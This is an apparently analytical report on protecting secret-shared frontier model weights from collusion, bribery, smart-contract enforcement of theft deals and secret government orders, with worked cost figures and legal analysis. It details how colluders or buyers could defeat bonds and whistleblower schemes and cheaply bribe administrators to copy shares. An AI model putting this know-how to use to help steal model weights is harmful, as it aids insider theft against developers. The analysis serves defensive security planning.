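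Distillation therefore limits what a commercial buyer would pay for shares. Suppose stolen weights would earn a company $450 million, and distilling the same model would earn it $200 million after costs. The company should pay at most $250 million for the weights, even if it ignores the risk of getting caught. That is far too little to buy shares from two firms that want $1 billion each.

The limit would rise if owners found a way to stop distillation. The agencies advise owners to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers it much harder to prevent distillers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

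### What a state would pay

A government doesn't need to earn its money back from customers. It may want a model for military planning, intelligence or finding weaknesses in other countries' software, and falling market prices are a poor guide to what a few months' lead in those fields is worth. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a longer lag than in general ability. The free alternative is therefore weaker in a field where states have the most use for a lead.

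A state would also get less from distillation than from the weights. Every question goes through the owner's service or an intermediary, so the owner may notice what the state is interested in and can refuse to answer. With the weights, a state can run the model in secret and train away its refusals. It can also search for inputs that make the model fail, which would be useful against an adversary that relies on the same model.

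A state's budget still limits what it can pay for shares, but that limit is high. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. For a state considering spending that much, $2 billion for two firms' shares would be 4% of one year's cost. The firms might ask for more, since getting caught selling to a hostile government could destroy them.

### The employee's price

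The buyer may not have to pay the firms at all, because an administrator with access to a firm's share can copy it. Suppose exposure would cost that administrator $10 million, counting lost earnings, legal costs and a generous sum for time in prison. At a p of 5%, the same formula gives a price of $500,000.

| | Loss if exposed | Price if p is 5% | Price if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $20 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
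| Employee | $10 million | $500,000 | $5 million |

Bribing two employees, one at each of two holders, would cost $1 million, while bribing the two firms would cost $2 billion. Even if detection became ten times likelier, bribing the employees would cost $10 million, well within the $250 million budget of the commercial buyer above. The owner's protection against bribery therefore depends on what it costs to bribe the cheapest people who can copy the shares, and the owner may overestimate that protection by looking at the firms' much larger potential losses.

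The formula probably understates the payment most people would want. Someone who fears prison may refuse a bet that looks good on average, and many would refuse any amount. But at each holder, the buyer needs only one employee who is in debt, angry or sympathetic to its cause.

Finding those people is risky for the buyer, and that risk may protect the weights more than the price does. Suppose one employee in five would report an offer. A buyer that approaches two people has a 64% chance that neither reports it. If each holder requires three people to act together to copy a share, the buyer needs six. The bribes still total only $3 million, but the chance that nobody reports the approach drops to 26%. A firm with $20 billion at stake has good reason to pay for such controls, so its L does help indirectly.

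### Would competitors refuse?

Companies that compete can still collude, as members of price-fixing cartels do. Protocol designers usually argue that competition will keep cloud companies from colluding, but whether it does depends on what each host could do with the weights.

A host that builds rival models has the most to gain. SpaceX, for example, develops its own models and rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Such a host needs no outside buyer and already has the staff and chips to use the weights. It could train its next model on the stolen model's answers, with no limit on the number of questions, and then delete the original. Suppose the weights gave it four months' progress and saved it a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing over four months of 2026. That would be worth about $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion required if p is 5% and L is $20 billion.

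Rivalry between hosts is a better safeguard against collusion when the hosts are unequal. Rival hosts also compete with the model's owner, so if both are four months behind it, pooling their shares lets both catch up without putting either ahead of the other. If one is almost level with the owner and the other is a year behind, the stronger host would gain little and would give its competitor a year's progress, so it should refuse unless the weaker one pays it very well.

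A host that has invested in the owner, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, has an extra reason to refuse. Suppose it owns 10% of a company worth $500 billion, and competition from stolen copies would cut that value by 4%. The host's stake would lose $2 billion whether or not anyone discovered the theft, so this loss isn't multiplied by p, and the host's price for colluding rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. The effect is much smaller if the host only uses the model internally, because the owner then loses few customers. An investor that also builds rival models, as Amazon and Google do, must weigh the damage to its stake against the benefit to its own products.

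A host with no AI business would mostly have to sell its share, and the buyer could later expose it. A large, profitable host, such as a telephone operator, is a good choice because it has a lot to lose and little use for the weights. A small data-centre company may look just as neutral, but it is much cheaper to bribe because it can't lose more than it is worth. At a p of 5%, a company worth $2 billion would have a price of at most $100 million, and one close to bankruptcy would want very little. Two such $2 billion companies would cost at most $200 million together, which even the commercial buyer with $250 million could afford.

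## Bribery contracts between colluders who distrust each other

Holders that would profit from colluding still have to trust each other. Whoever sends its share first may get nothing back, and either party may later report the other to the owner. No court will enforce an agreement to steal a model. Yakira and colleagues use this distrust as a defence. Their participants leave deposits with an escrow service, and anyone who reports a collusion collects a reward while all the others lose their deposits. This puts the colluders in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by informing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone kept quiet.

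The defence works only if colluders can't make binding promises. A smart contract lets them make such promises without a court to enforce them. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and it holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules.

### A collector who promises immunity

Goyal and colleagues begin their work on traceable shares with a collector who advertises on the internet for shares of Alice's data and pays $100 to each server that responds. Before sending its share, the server applies a function supplied by the collector, which can strip out anything that identifies the server and encrypt the rest. If Alice obtained the result, she could not use it as proof in court, just as she could not use an ordinary share.

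Bob runs one of the servers. His small company is struggling against bigger rivals, and a lawsuit from Alice would bankrupt it, but he studies the scheme and concludes that she could never prove he took part. He sells his share, reasoning that it would be useless to the collector and harmless to Alice if nobody else sold, and that refusing would only lose him the money if many others did.

Immunity matters more than the $100. If immunity cut the chance of exposure from 5% to 0.1%, a firm with $20 billion to lose would want a bribe of only $20 million instead of $1 billion. But a collector can't stop employees from talking or the stolen model from turning up, so a real holder would discount the promise heavily.

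Tracing schemes are meant to make the promise false, but they have had setbacks. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that a collector can easily build a reconstruction program that escapes the guarantees of every earlier scheme, and proposed stronger ones. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) then proved an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries.

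### Three contracts that undo one another

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* analyses a contest between a client and two clouds. The client pays both to do the same calculation and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a trusted referee repeats the calculation and identifies the cheat. Each cloud would like to skip the work and make up an answer, and if both send the same made-up answer, the client won't notice.

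Suppose the client pays each cloud $10, the work costs each cloud $6, the referee charges $25, and each cloud leaves a $40 deposit. These amounts are invented but meet the paper's conditions.

The client's contract, called the Prisoner's contract, rewards a cloud for betraying the other. Two clouds that cheat together make $10 each, compared with $4 for honest work. But if one cheats and the other does the work, the honest one also receives the cheater's $40 deposit, less the referee's fee, and ends up with $19. Each cloud knows the other would be tempted by this, so neither risks cheating.

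The Colluder's contract removes the temptation to betray. One cloud, called the ringleader, pays the other, called the follower, a $2 bribe. Each cloud also deposits another $60, which it loses to its partner if it breaks the agreement. A follower that betrays the ringleader now gets $19 from the client but loses $60, while one that cheats as agreed makes $12.

The client restores the temptation to betray with the Traitor's contract, which it offers to the first cloud that reports a collusion. The follower tells the client about the plan, then signs the Colluder's contract anyway and sends the agreed wrong answer, while secretly giving the client the right one. Because the follower has done what it promised the ringleader, it keeps the bribe and gets its $60 back. The client also refunds the $40 that the follower forfeits for cheating and adds a reward, which leaves the follower with $21.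 A cloud that falsely reports a collusion loses $25.

| Contracts in force | What the clouds do | Ringleader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's | Both work honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Prisoner's | Both cheat | $10 | $10 |
| Prisoner's | Only the ringleader cheats | −$40 | $19 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | Both cheat | $8 | $12 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | Only the ringleader cheats | $20 | −$41 |
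| All three | Both cheat, follower reports | −$42 | $21 |

A ringleader that expects to lose $42 never proposes the deal, and both clouds do the work for $4.

The solution depends on the referee, who can check the clouds' answers by repeating the calculation. The paper covers only wrong answers, not breaches of confidentiality. If the two clouds had swapped shares of a model, their answers would still be right, and the referee would clear them both. The client would then return their deposits and have no reason to pay a traitor. The colluders have less trouble checking on each other, since each can at least see whether its partner has sent something. The paper also assumes that outsiders don't offer bribes, though for a frontier model such bribes may be the main reason to collude.

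### Colluders who move last

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewarding colluders for evidence would not be enough to prevent collusion, even if pooling shares always left at least one colluder with such evidence. The owner has to announce its rules first, so the colluders can write a contract designed to defeat those rules. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion.

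The colluders' contract can hold deposits of any size and burn them or share them out, depending on whether anyone reports. It can also control joint accounts so that no member can take a reward alone. The colluders may arrange their joint computation so that only certain members receive the evidence. They can also all agree to report themselves and divide the reward, if that leaves each of them better off than staying honest.

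In the simplest version, the contract burns every colluder's deposit as soon as anyone claims the owner's reward. If reporting pays $50 million and each colluder has locked up $60 million, a reporter loses $10 million. Anonymous reporting doesn't help, because the contract burns every deposit no matter who reported. Evidence that names every colluder doesn't help either. The owner could offer a larger reward, but in this model rewards come out of the holders' deposits with the owner, which limits their size. Kelkar and colleagues prove that colluders can always lock up enough to make reporting unprofitable, and with two holders each needs to lock up only as much as it has deposited with the owner.

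This defeats schemes that rely on making betrayal more profitable than silence, including *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025). A similar clause would defeat the Traitor's contract. If the Colluder's contract burned the bribe and both $60 deposits whenever the client called the referee, a follower that reported would lose $41 instead of making $21.

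Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) designed a form of secret sharing intended to produce evidence of collusion even when the colluders can use a smart contract. Kelkar and colleagues reply that it covers only one retaliation strategy. Kelkar and colleagues' own result assumes that the colluders can raise the money, which small holders may be unable to do if the deposits are large.

### What bribery contracts can already do

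A contract can also remove the risk of being the only one to join. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) describes a contract in which an attacker deposits a bribe for the computers that run a blockchain, and each computer that joins adds its own deposit. If too few join, everyone gets their money back, so joining costs nothing. Once enough have joined, the contract issues the attack instructions and burns the deposit of any computer that doesn't follow them. Share holders also face the risk of being the only one to join.

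In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built three working bribery contracts for Ethereum, a large blockchain. Its validators, who vote on which transactions to accept, have staked about $115 billion as security. One contract buys their votes, another pays them to leave, and the third auctions influence over the random numbers that decide who proposes transactions. The vote-buying contract costs about $5 to set up. The researchers calculate that bribes totaling less than $334 could make the network abandon a block of transactions it would otherwise have kept. By their formula, an attacker with almost no stake would need just over half the validators to accept bribes.

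Enforcement is therefore cheap, but the size of these bribes is a poor guide to what a share would cost. The validators would accept small bribes because the votes in question don't put their stakes at risk, whereas a large cloud company could lose billions.

The contracts also work because a validator can use a digital signature to prove what it did, and the contract checks the signature before it pays. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues point out that on blockchains like Bitcoin's, nobody could write such a contract to pay a miner to quit, because no record on the blockchain shows that the miner has switched off its machines for good. Similarly, a contract to buy shares can't verify some parts of the deal, such as whether the seller has sold the same share to someone else or will do so later.

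### When the secret is terabytes long

A blockchain has little room for data, so a contract couldn't hold an 8-terabyte share. It could hold a hash, a short code computed from the file, and pay the seller for delivering a file that matches. But the buyer couldn't tell from the hash whether the file was a real share or random noise. If the share is a 32-byte seed, the contract can hold all of it, which is another reason for owners to avoid seeds.

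The model's size also makes it less attractive for one holder to take another's share without handing over its own. Two holders that both want the model can swap their shares in small pieces, so that neither is ever more than one piece ahead. A holder that quits halfway is left with half a model, which is useless. If it quits just before the end, its partner lacks perhaps a thousandth of the weights, and that copy would probably still work or be easy to repair. Holders who swap this way hardly need an escrow service for the exchange, though they may still want protection against being reported.

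Goyal and colleagues suggest that a buyer could check whether shares are genuine by testing whether they all lie on a single curve. This requires more shares than the threshold. In the earlier two-of-three example, all three points lie on one line, so a false third point would miss the line through the other two. A buyer with only two shares learns nothing from the test, because any two points lie on some line. The test is also uninformative in an all-of-n scheme, where the shares are added together, because any set of numbers has a sum.

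A buyer can also test shares by combining samples from them and checking whether the results are small enough to be weights. In the earlier 16-bit example, only 512 of the 65,536 possible values are plausible weights, so a fake share would pass at each position one time in 128. Checking ten random positions would almost certainly expose it. But the test needs samples from every share, so the first seller to come forward can't use it to prove that its file is more than noise.

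The owner normally knows every share, so it could pose as a corrupt holder and pass a spot check while revealing only a handful of weights. A buyer that fears this trap has to investigate its sellers, which takes time and reveals the plan to more people.

The colluders could use the model for themselves without showing each other their shares. They already run it together under MPC and could answer their own queries the same way, so neither would have to hand over anything the other could steal. But this would be slow. PUMA needed 1.8 gigabytes of communication per token for a small model. At that rate, a billion tokens would fill a 100-gigabit-per-second connection for four and a half years, and a frontier model would probably need much more. This is too slow for a company that wanted to sell the model's work, though a spy agency with a few important questions could put up with it.

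A trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator, would be much faster. Both holders could check that its software would release answers but never weights, then load their shares into it. At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, all protected and linked together. If one holder housed the chips, the other would have to trust the hardware to resist physical tampering.

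*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) tries to block both routes. Anyone who rebuilds a secret shared this way must compute an enormous number of hashes. An ordinary computer can do this quickly, but the paper assumes that MPC and TEEs can't. One colluder therefore has to compute the hashes on its own machine, which leaves it with proof it can use against a partner.

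The method is meant for secrets that will become public anyway, such as sealed bids, not for a running model. It treats any joint computation that reveals something about the secret as a leak, and every answer from a model reveals something about the weights. Similarly, Kelkar and colleagues note that if a cryptocurrency wallet's key is shared this way, the holders can't sign even one payment under MPC without revealing the key to one of them. An owner could still use the method to protect the key to an encrypted backup.

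The colluders' deposits must stay locked for as long as the owner offers a reward for reporting collusion, because a colluder that gets its deposit back can then report its partner and collect the reward. The offer could last until years after the model is obsolete. At a discount rate of 10%, locking up $1 billion for five years without interest costs a firm about $380 million. Two firms would lose $760 million between them, more than the $450 million that the commercial thief in the earlier example made from the weights. If each deposited $100 million instead, they would lose only $76 million between them.

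### Buyers that need no contract

Dziembowski and colleagues exclude the case of a single party that controls enough holders to rebuild the secret, because that party has nobody to bargain with and nobody who might report it. It could be an intruder in every holder's network, a company that has bought the holders, or a government that can compel them.

A powerful buyer that has to pay for shares can also do without a contract. An intelligence service that cheats its sources will struggle to recruit more, so a seller has some reason to expect payment. The service may also be able to protect a seller who is found out, or threaten one who is thinking of talking. A large firm could pay through ordinary business, for example by placing generous orders with a holder over several years and stopping them if anything went wrong. This needs no locked deposits, and the only records it leaves are ordinary-looking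 invoices.

Large cloud companies may also trust each other enough to collude without smart contracts. Price-fixing cartels can't enforce their agreements in court either, yet some last for years because their members expect to keep dealing with each other. Smart contracts help parties without such ties most, such as small hosting companies or individual employees, who may have no other way to hold each other to a deal.

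## Bonds, whistleblower rewards and legal liability as deterrents

An owner can make collusion less attractive by raising L, the amount a holder loses if its collusion is discovered, or p, the chance of discovery. Fines, lawsuits and bonds raise L. A bond is money that a holder deposits in advance and forfeits if somebody proves misconduct. Rewards for whistleblowers raise p. All of these measures depend on evidence that will convince whoever imposes the penalty.

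### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a holder would gain G by colluding and has a probability p of being caught. If caught, it would lose its bond, B, and a further amount, L, such as future business. Collusion stops being profitable once p × (L + B) reaches G, so the smallest bond that works is G/p − L. If G is $1 billion and p is 5%, the holder needs $20 billion at stake. A cloud company that would lose $20 billion in future business needs no bond, while one that would lose $2 billion needs a bond of $18 billion.

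| Chance of losing the stake | Stake needed to deter a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 15% | $6.7 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |

Enforcing a bond also requires stronger evidence than damaging a holder's reputation does. Customers may leave a holder because they strongly suspect it of colluding, but an escrow agent needs proof before it takes billions of dollars. If the owner could prove only half of the cases it discovered, deterring a holder with nothing else to lose would require a bond of $40 billion.

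Locking up that much money is expensive. If capital costs the holder 10% a year and the bond earns 4% in safe investments, an $18 billion bond costs the holder about $1.1 billion a year. That is more than the gain from the collusion the bond is supposed to deter, and the owner would pay it through higher fees.

A single leak can also bring colluders profit for a long time. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, prove that a penalty deters a committee holding shares of a decryption key if and only if it covers the discounted value of everything one leak unlocks, no matter when the group chooses to leak. If the group might not be caught, the fine multiplied by the chance of exposure must cover that value.

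In a worked example, the data from one period are worth $50,000 to the colluders, and each later period counts for 5% less than the one before. If the committee changes its key every period, an expected penalty of $50,000 is enough to deter collusion. If a key lasts four periods, the penalty must be about $185,000, and if the key never changes, $1 million. A $500,000 fine with a 40% chance of tracing the leak gives an expected penalty of $200,000, which is enough if the key changes at least every four periods but only a fifth of what is needed if it never changes.

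A model owner can't limit a leak by changing keys. Refreshing the shares makes old ones useless, but an already rebuilt model keeps working and loses value only as better models appear. The commercial thief in the earlier example made a total of about $450 million, so deterring that thief would take a stake of $9 billion if p is 5%.

Even that figure could be too low. Lin and colleagues note that their formula gives only a minimum for secrets never meant for release, because a leak can also expose past information. Holders that had kept records of their computations could pool them and read users' old queries. The formula also assumes that a leak is public and ends the leakers' role as holders. Holders that colluded undetected would receive shares of the next model too, so a bond the owner can take only once would have to cover every model they stole.

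The total also depends on the threshold. Suppose a group would gain $1 billion by colluding, so its members must have $20 billion at stake between them. If all five holders must take part, each can post $4 billion. If any three are enough, every group of three must have $20 billion at stake, so each holder must post about $6.7 billion and the total rises to about $33 billion.

### Making colluders race to report

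A bond can be much smaller if colluders expect their partners to inform on them. Gong and colleagues explain the idea with a guessing game. A host splits a random bit, 0 or 1, among several players, who can recover it only by combining all their shares. The first to announce the right answer wins $2 and everyone else loses $4. A wrong guess also costs $4, so guessing blindly loses $1 on average. If two players recover the bit together, both will rush to announce it. Each has an even chance of winning, so each loses $1 on average and would do better not to recover the bit.

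Their mechanism for private information retrieval (PIR) works in the same way. Each server earns a fee for answering a query and leaves a deposit. The first server to report collusion escapes punishment, and its partners pay a penalty. The analysis has three stages, in which the servers decide whether to collude, whether to give each other true data, and whether to report.

Suppose two servers each earn a $1 fee for honest work, face a $200 penalty if reported for colluding, and value the secret at $100. Once they have the secret, each expects the other to report, so both rush to report first. Each gains $100 but has an even chance of losing $200, so on average it ends up with roughly nothing, compared with $1 for honest work. A server can also cheat its partner by sending false data and then reporting it. According to the theorem, rational servers will either refuse to collude or send each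 other gibberish, provided the fee plus (k − 1)/k of the penalty exceeds the secret's value to a server, where k is the number of servers sharing the secret.

This condition doesn't include the owner's chance of detecting collusion, because the colluders do the detecting. For a secret worth $1 billion to each of two holders, a penalty of about $2 billion would be enough, a tenth of the earlier figure.

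### Why the spare servers matter

Servers that expect to work together again can discourage informing by refusing to collude with any server that has informed before, so an informer loses all its future gains from collusion. To prevent this retaliation, Gong and colleagues have each user pick servers at random from a large pool, so an informer rarely meets the same partner twice.

With two servers per query, the reward for reporting must exceed δ/(1 − δ) × V/(ℓ − 1). Here V is the secret's value, ℓ is the number of servers in the pool, and δ is how much a server values money in the next round compared with money now. With V at $100 and δ at 0.99, the formula gives these figures:

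| Servers in the pool | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.99 |
| 100 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,100 |
| 2 | $9,900 |

The penalty and the fee must each be at least as large as the reward, or a user could team up with one server to frame the other and collect the reward. With ten servers, users would therefore pay more than $1,100 per query to protect a secret worth $100.

A frontier model can't use a pool of thousands of servers. In PIR, every server stores the same database, and the secret is the query, which the user reveals only in pieces to the servers they pick. With a model, the secret is the shares that the servers hold. If 5,000 servers held one share and 5,000 held the other, any of 25 million pairs of servers could rebuild the weights.

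If there are few holders, the owner could instead fix an end date. In the last round the holders have no future collusion to protect, so they would inform on each other. Knowing this, they would also inform in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Gong and colleagues prove that with a known number of rounds the original condition is enough, without spare servers or rewards. But large cloud companies deal with each other in many markets, so a company that informed under one contract could still suffer for it elsewhere.

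The mechanism also can't make members of a tightly knit group inform on each other, and a server that has left with its deposit can sell the information it holds without penalty. Gong and colleagues propose keeping deposits locked for some time after a server's last query. For model weights, the deposits would have to stay locked until the model is obsolete.

### Penalising the right holders

Applying the race to ordinary secret sharing creates a new problem because a report doesn't identify the colluders. If any three of five holders can rebuild a secret, the report proves only that some three of them did. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* offers two mechanisms to address this.

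The simpler one rewards the first holder to prove it knows something about the secret and penalises all the others. It works if the penalty plus the fee, minus the reward, exceeds twice the secret's value, and if at least two members of every group able to rebuild the secret care about money. With a value of $1 billion and a reward of $100 million, the penalty must exceed $2.1 billion minus the fee. But in the three-of-five case, two malicious holders could recruit a third, which would report and collect the reward, and the two innocent holders would lose their bonds.

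The other mechanism restricts which groups can rebuild the secret. For example, seven holders can form 35 trios, but the owner can arrange the shares so that only seven of them work and any two holders belong to exactly one working trio. When two colluders report, their identities reveal the third. Innocent holders are then safe even if two others are malicious. However, this mechanism deters collusion only if all the holders are rational, and three failures can stop the service if they hit the wrong holders, where it would otherwise take five. The paper proves that no mechanism can fully protect innocent holders without some restriction of this kind.

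Both mechanisms assume that no outsider offers unknown and unlimited payments. An intelligence service that wants a frontier model might do exactly that.

Bonds and whistleblower rewards also require evidence that a holder has learned the secret weights. A model owner could publish a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them, and a colluder could then prove that it has some of the real weights. But the owner also has the weights, so it could give a few to one holder, which would report a collusion that never happened and split the reward with the owner. Kelkar and colleagues describe the same problem for customers who keep a copy of the key to their own cryptocurrency wallet, and leave it unsolved. Charging the owner fees larger than the reward would remove the profit, but the rewards here run to billions of dollars, so the fees would too. Holders would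 be unwise to post large bonds, because the owner could take them this way.

### How much colluders must lock up in reply

Colluders can use their own contract to punish informers. Kelkar and colleagues show that no bond can rule this out, but they calculate how expensive an owner can make it.

Say five holders are all needed to rebuild a model worth $1 billion to each of them, and each posts a $2 billion bond. If exactly one reports, it receives all $10 billion. If two or more report, everyone loses their bond and nobody gets a reward. The colluders might agree that one of them will report and share the money. The other four would each gain $1 billion from the model and lose $2 billion in bond, so the informer must pay each of them at least $1 billion. The four can rely on being paid only if the informer has locked up $4 billion in advance.

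For each dollar of a holder's bond beyond the model's value to that holder, each colluder must lock up t − 1 dollars, where t is the threshold. Kelkar and colleagues give an example with 1,000 participants, in which an extra $1,000 bond from each means that each colluder must lock up about $1 million. With two holders, the multiplier is only one. If the model is worth $1 billion to each holder and each posts a $2 billion bond, each needs to lock up only $1 billion to collude. Kelkar and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can do better when only one colluder has the evidence.

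The owner has to know what the model is worth to a colluder to set the bond. The equivalent value is easy to determine for a wallet with a known balance. Kelkar and colleagues suspect that good mechanisms may be impossible when the value can change sharply. A model's value to a spy agency could jump overnight if somebody found that it was unusually good at breaking into computers.

### Proof that colluders can't avoid creating

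Secret sharing with snitching, the hash-based scheme described earlier, is designed to guarantee evidence of collusion. It forces one colluder to compute the hashes on its own machine, which leaves that colluder with proof against a partner. This avoids two problems that Dziembowski and colleagues identify with a simpler scheme, in which the owner signs each share so that anyone who receives one from another holder can prove it. In that scheme, the sender can strip off the signature, or the colluders can use MPC and never see each other's shares.

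The scheme formally guarantees that if colluders learn anything about the secret, at least one of them can produce such a proof. It also guarantees that nobody can frame an innocent holder, even if the owner and all the other holders conspire to do it. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence in court than a recovered share that the owner could have made itself.

The 2024 version requires honest holders to compute hashes under MPC when the owner distributes the shares. With five holders and a standard security setting of 128, this takes 3,200 hashes. Bormet and colleagues removed that step in their 2025 version, which is designed to handle colluders who can use a smart contract.

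None of this suits a model that is answering queries. Answering honestly would produce the same evidence as theft, so the scheme would treat every answer as a leak. The owner could give the holders a second, ordinary set of shares for running the model, but colluders would pool those instead.

Colluders might also sell answers instead of weights by running the model together for a customer who doesn't appear in the owner's records. Kelkar and colleagues show that such customers can expose a service if its output proves where it came from, as a digital signature does, but a model's answer is only text and contains no such proof.

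### Paying employees to talk

Rewards may work better when the owner offers them to people instead of companies. Two firms can lock up money to guarantee each other's silence, but they would struggle to collect deposits from every engineer, lawyer and accountant who might find out about the collusion.

If five people at each of two holders know about the collusion, and each has a 10% chance of accepting a large reward for reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. The stake needed to deter a $1 billion gain then falls from $20 billion to about $1.5 billion. If a share is just a 32-byte seed and only one administrator at each firm knows about the collusion, the chance is 19% and the required stake is $5.3 billion. A reward of $50 million would be much smaller than either bond, and the owner pays it only if somebody comes forward with evidence. Messages, access records and the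 stolen files might provide that evidence without any special cryptography.

### Criminal penalties and lawsuits

In the United States, someone who steals a trade secret for commercial gain can go to prison for up to 10 years under the Economic Espionage Act. If the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government, the maximum is 15 years and a $5 million fine. A court can fine a company up to three times the stolen secret's value to that company, including the research costs the company avoided. In a civil suit, the owner can recover its losses and the thief's gains, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was deliberate.

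A fine of three times the gain deters a company only if its chance of conviction is above one in three. If a civil award added another three times the gain, a chance above one in six would be enough. If the chance were 5%, the penalties would have to total 20 times the gain. The civil award could come close to that if the owner lost far more than the thief gained, which might happen if a small firm sold its share cheaply.

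A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. The owner needs enough evidence to start a civil case, but can then demand the holder's internal documents. Prison may deter executives more than fines do, because shareholders can bear a fine but not a prison sentence.

### What a cloud contract leaves uncovered

Large cloud providers' standard agreements generally limit damages to about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, with exceptions. A host that receives $10 billion a year from one customer would face a cap of around $10 billion. Anthropic took in that much in less than eight weeks in the third quarter of 2026. A holder that earns $50 million a year would face a cap of $50 million, which at a p of 5% adds only $2.5 million to the expected cost of colluding.

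Courts often refuse to enforce a liability cap when a company's wrongdoing was deliberate. The cap matters more when the holder was careless, for example if it failed to stop an employee from copying a share. A frontier developer has the bargaining power to demand unlimited liability for any misuse of shares, but a holder worth $2 billion still can't pay more than that.

Cloud customers usually rely on reports from outside auditors, who check that controls such as access limits exist and work. These reports cannot show that nobody copied a share. An owner could negotiate surprise inspections and have an independent party keep the access records. If these measures raised p from 5% to 10%, they would halve the stake needed and might be a better use of money than a larger bond.

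Insurance does little to fill the gap. Cyberattack policies commonly cover up to hundreds of millions of dollars, far below the sums at stake here, and insurers normally exclude a company's own deliberate crimes. A policy that covers theft by a rogue employee weakens the holder's reason to tighten lax controls, because the holder loses less if they fail. Borrowing doesn't make bonds cheap either. Kelkar and colleagues argue that a lender would have little reason to lend without full collateral, because it would risk losing the money.

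### Those whom penalties don't deter

A foreign intelligence service doesn't post a bond, and American courts have little power to punish it. It can also promise to cover a holder's losses. If a company has a 5% chance of forfeiting $20 billion and believes the state will repay it, that promise costs the state $1 billion on average.

A penalty can't change the decision of a holder under a government order unless the penalty is worse than the consequences of defying the order. Holders would want contracts that exempt them from the penalty in such cases. But an exemption would give a holder that wanted to collude a reason to invite an order, and if the order were secret, the owner might never be able to check whether it existed.

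An employee with $200,000 in savings can't be made to pay $20 billion. The employer's bond gives the company a reason to watch its staff closely, but the person who copies the share forfeits none of that money. Prison is the main threat to that person, and it is less of a deterrent to someone who expects to escape abroad or acts out of conviction.

A hacked holder never weighed the gain from leaking its share against the penalty. The owner could still give holders a reason to improve their security by making them forfeit their bonds for any leak, whatever the cause. With $20 billion at stake, cutting the yearly chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $100 million a year to the holder. But a holder that discovered a break-in would then have a $20 billion incentive to hide it, while the owner would need to know at once so that it could replace the shares before the intruder reached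 the next holder.

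## Secret government orders to several cloud providers at once

A government with authority over every holder can obtain the shares without bribing anyone. It can order each holder to hand over its share and forbid it to tell the owner, then add the shares together itself. The holders don't have to trust each other or even be in contact, and each may believe it is the only one that received an order. Their contracts may require them to warn the owner, but a lawful gag order overrides a contract.

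Encryption often limits what a company can hand over to the government. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a provider of end-to-end encrypted messaging has only scrambled text that it can't decrypt. A single share of a model is just as unreadable, but the government can also order the other holders to hand over the shares needed to read it.

The table compares four American powers. No published court ruling deals with an order for model weights, so the last column is partly conjecture.

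| Power | Who can receive an order | What it can demand | Secrecy | Would it reach a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Nearly any company that handles or stores data | Foreigners' messages and stored files | Classified | Possibly, if the owner is foreign |
| National security letter | Communications and financial companies | Customer and payment records | The FBI can impose a gag | No |
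| Search warrant | Communications and cloud companies | Evidence of a crime | A court can impose a gag | Yes, if the share is evidence |
| Defense Production Act | Nearly any business | Priority for government orders, and information | No general gag | Doubtful |

### Section 702 and foreign owners

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the general rules for up to a year at a time. The agencies then choose their targets, about 350,000 in 2025, without seeking the court's approval for each one. They send companies instructions called directives.

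The law requires help from a very broad range of companies. It has long covered phone companies, email services and companies that sell storage or computing to the public, which would include a large cloud company acting as a holder. In 2022 the court sided with an unnamed company that said one of its services fell outside the definition. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law, told Congress that the service was reportedly a data centre for cloud computing. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may be used to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists homes and restaurants among the exceptions. The Biden administration promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but Goitein points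 out that the promise doesn't bind later administrations.

The government can make a much narrower range of demands. It may target only foreigners abroad, not "U.S. persons", which include American companies according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. An agency therefore can't lawfully use Section 702 to take an American developer's weights. It also can't target the developer's engineer in London as a way of targeting the company, because the law forbids such "reverse targeting".

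A foreign developer has less protection. Suppose a French company splits its model among three American clouds. An agency could target the engineer in Paris who manages the accounts and direct each cloud to hand over the files in them. Orders under the Act can require stored files such as photos and device backups, according to Apple's transparency report. The agency would also have to be seeking foreign intelligence, which includes information about a foreign territory that relates to American defence. A foreign model that was unusually good at hacking might qualify, but nobody has publicly tested that argument.

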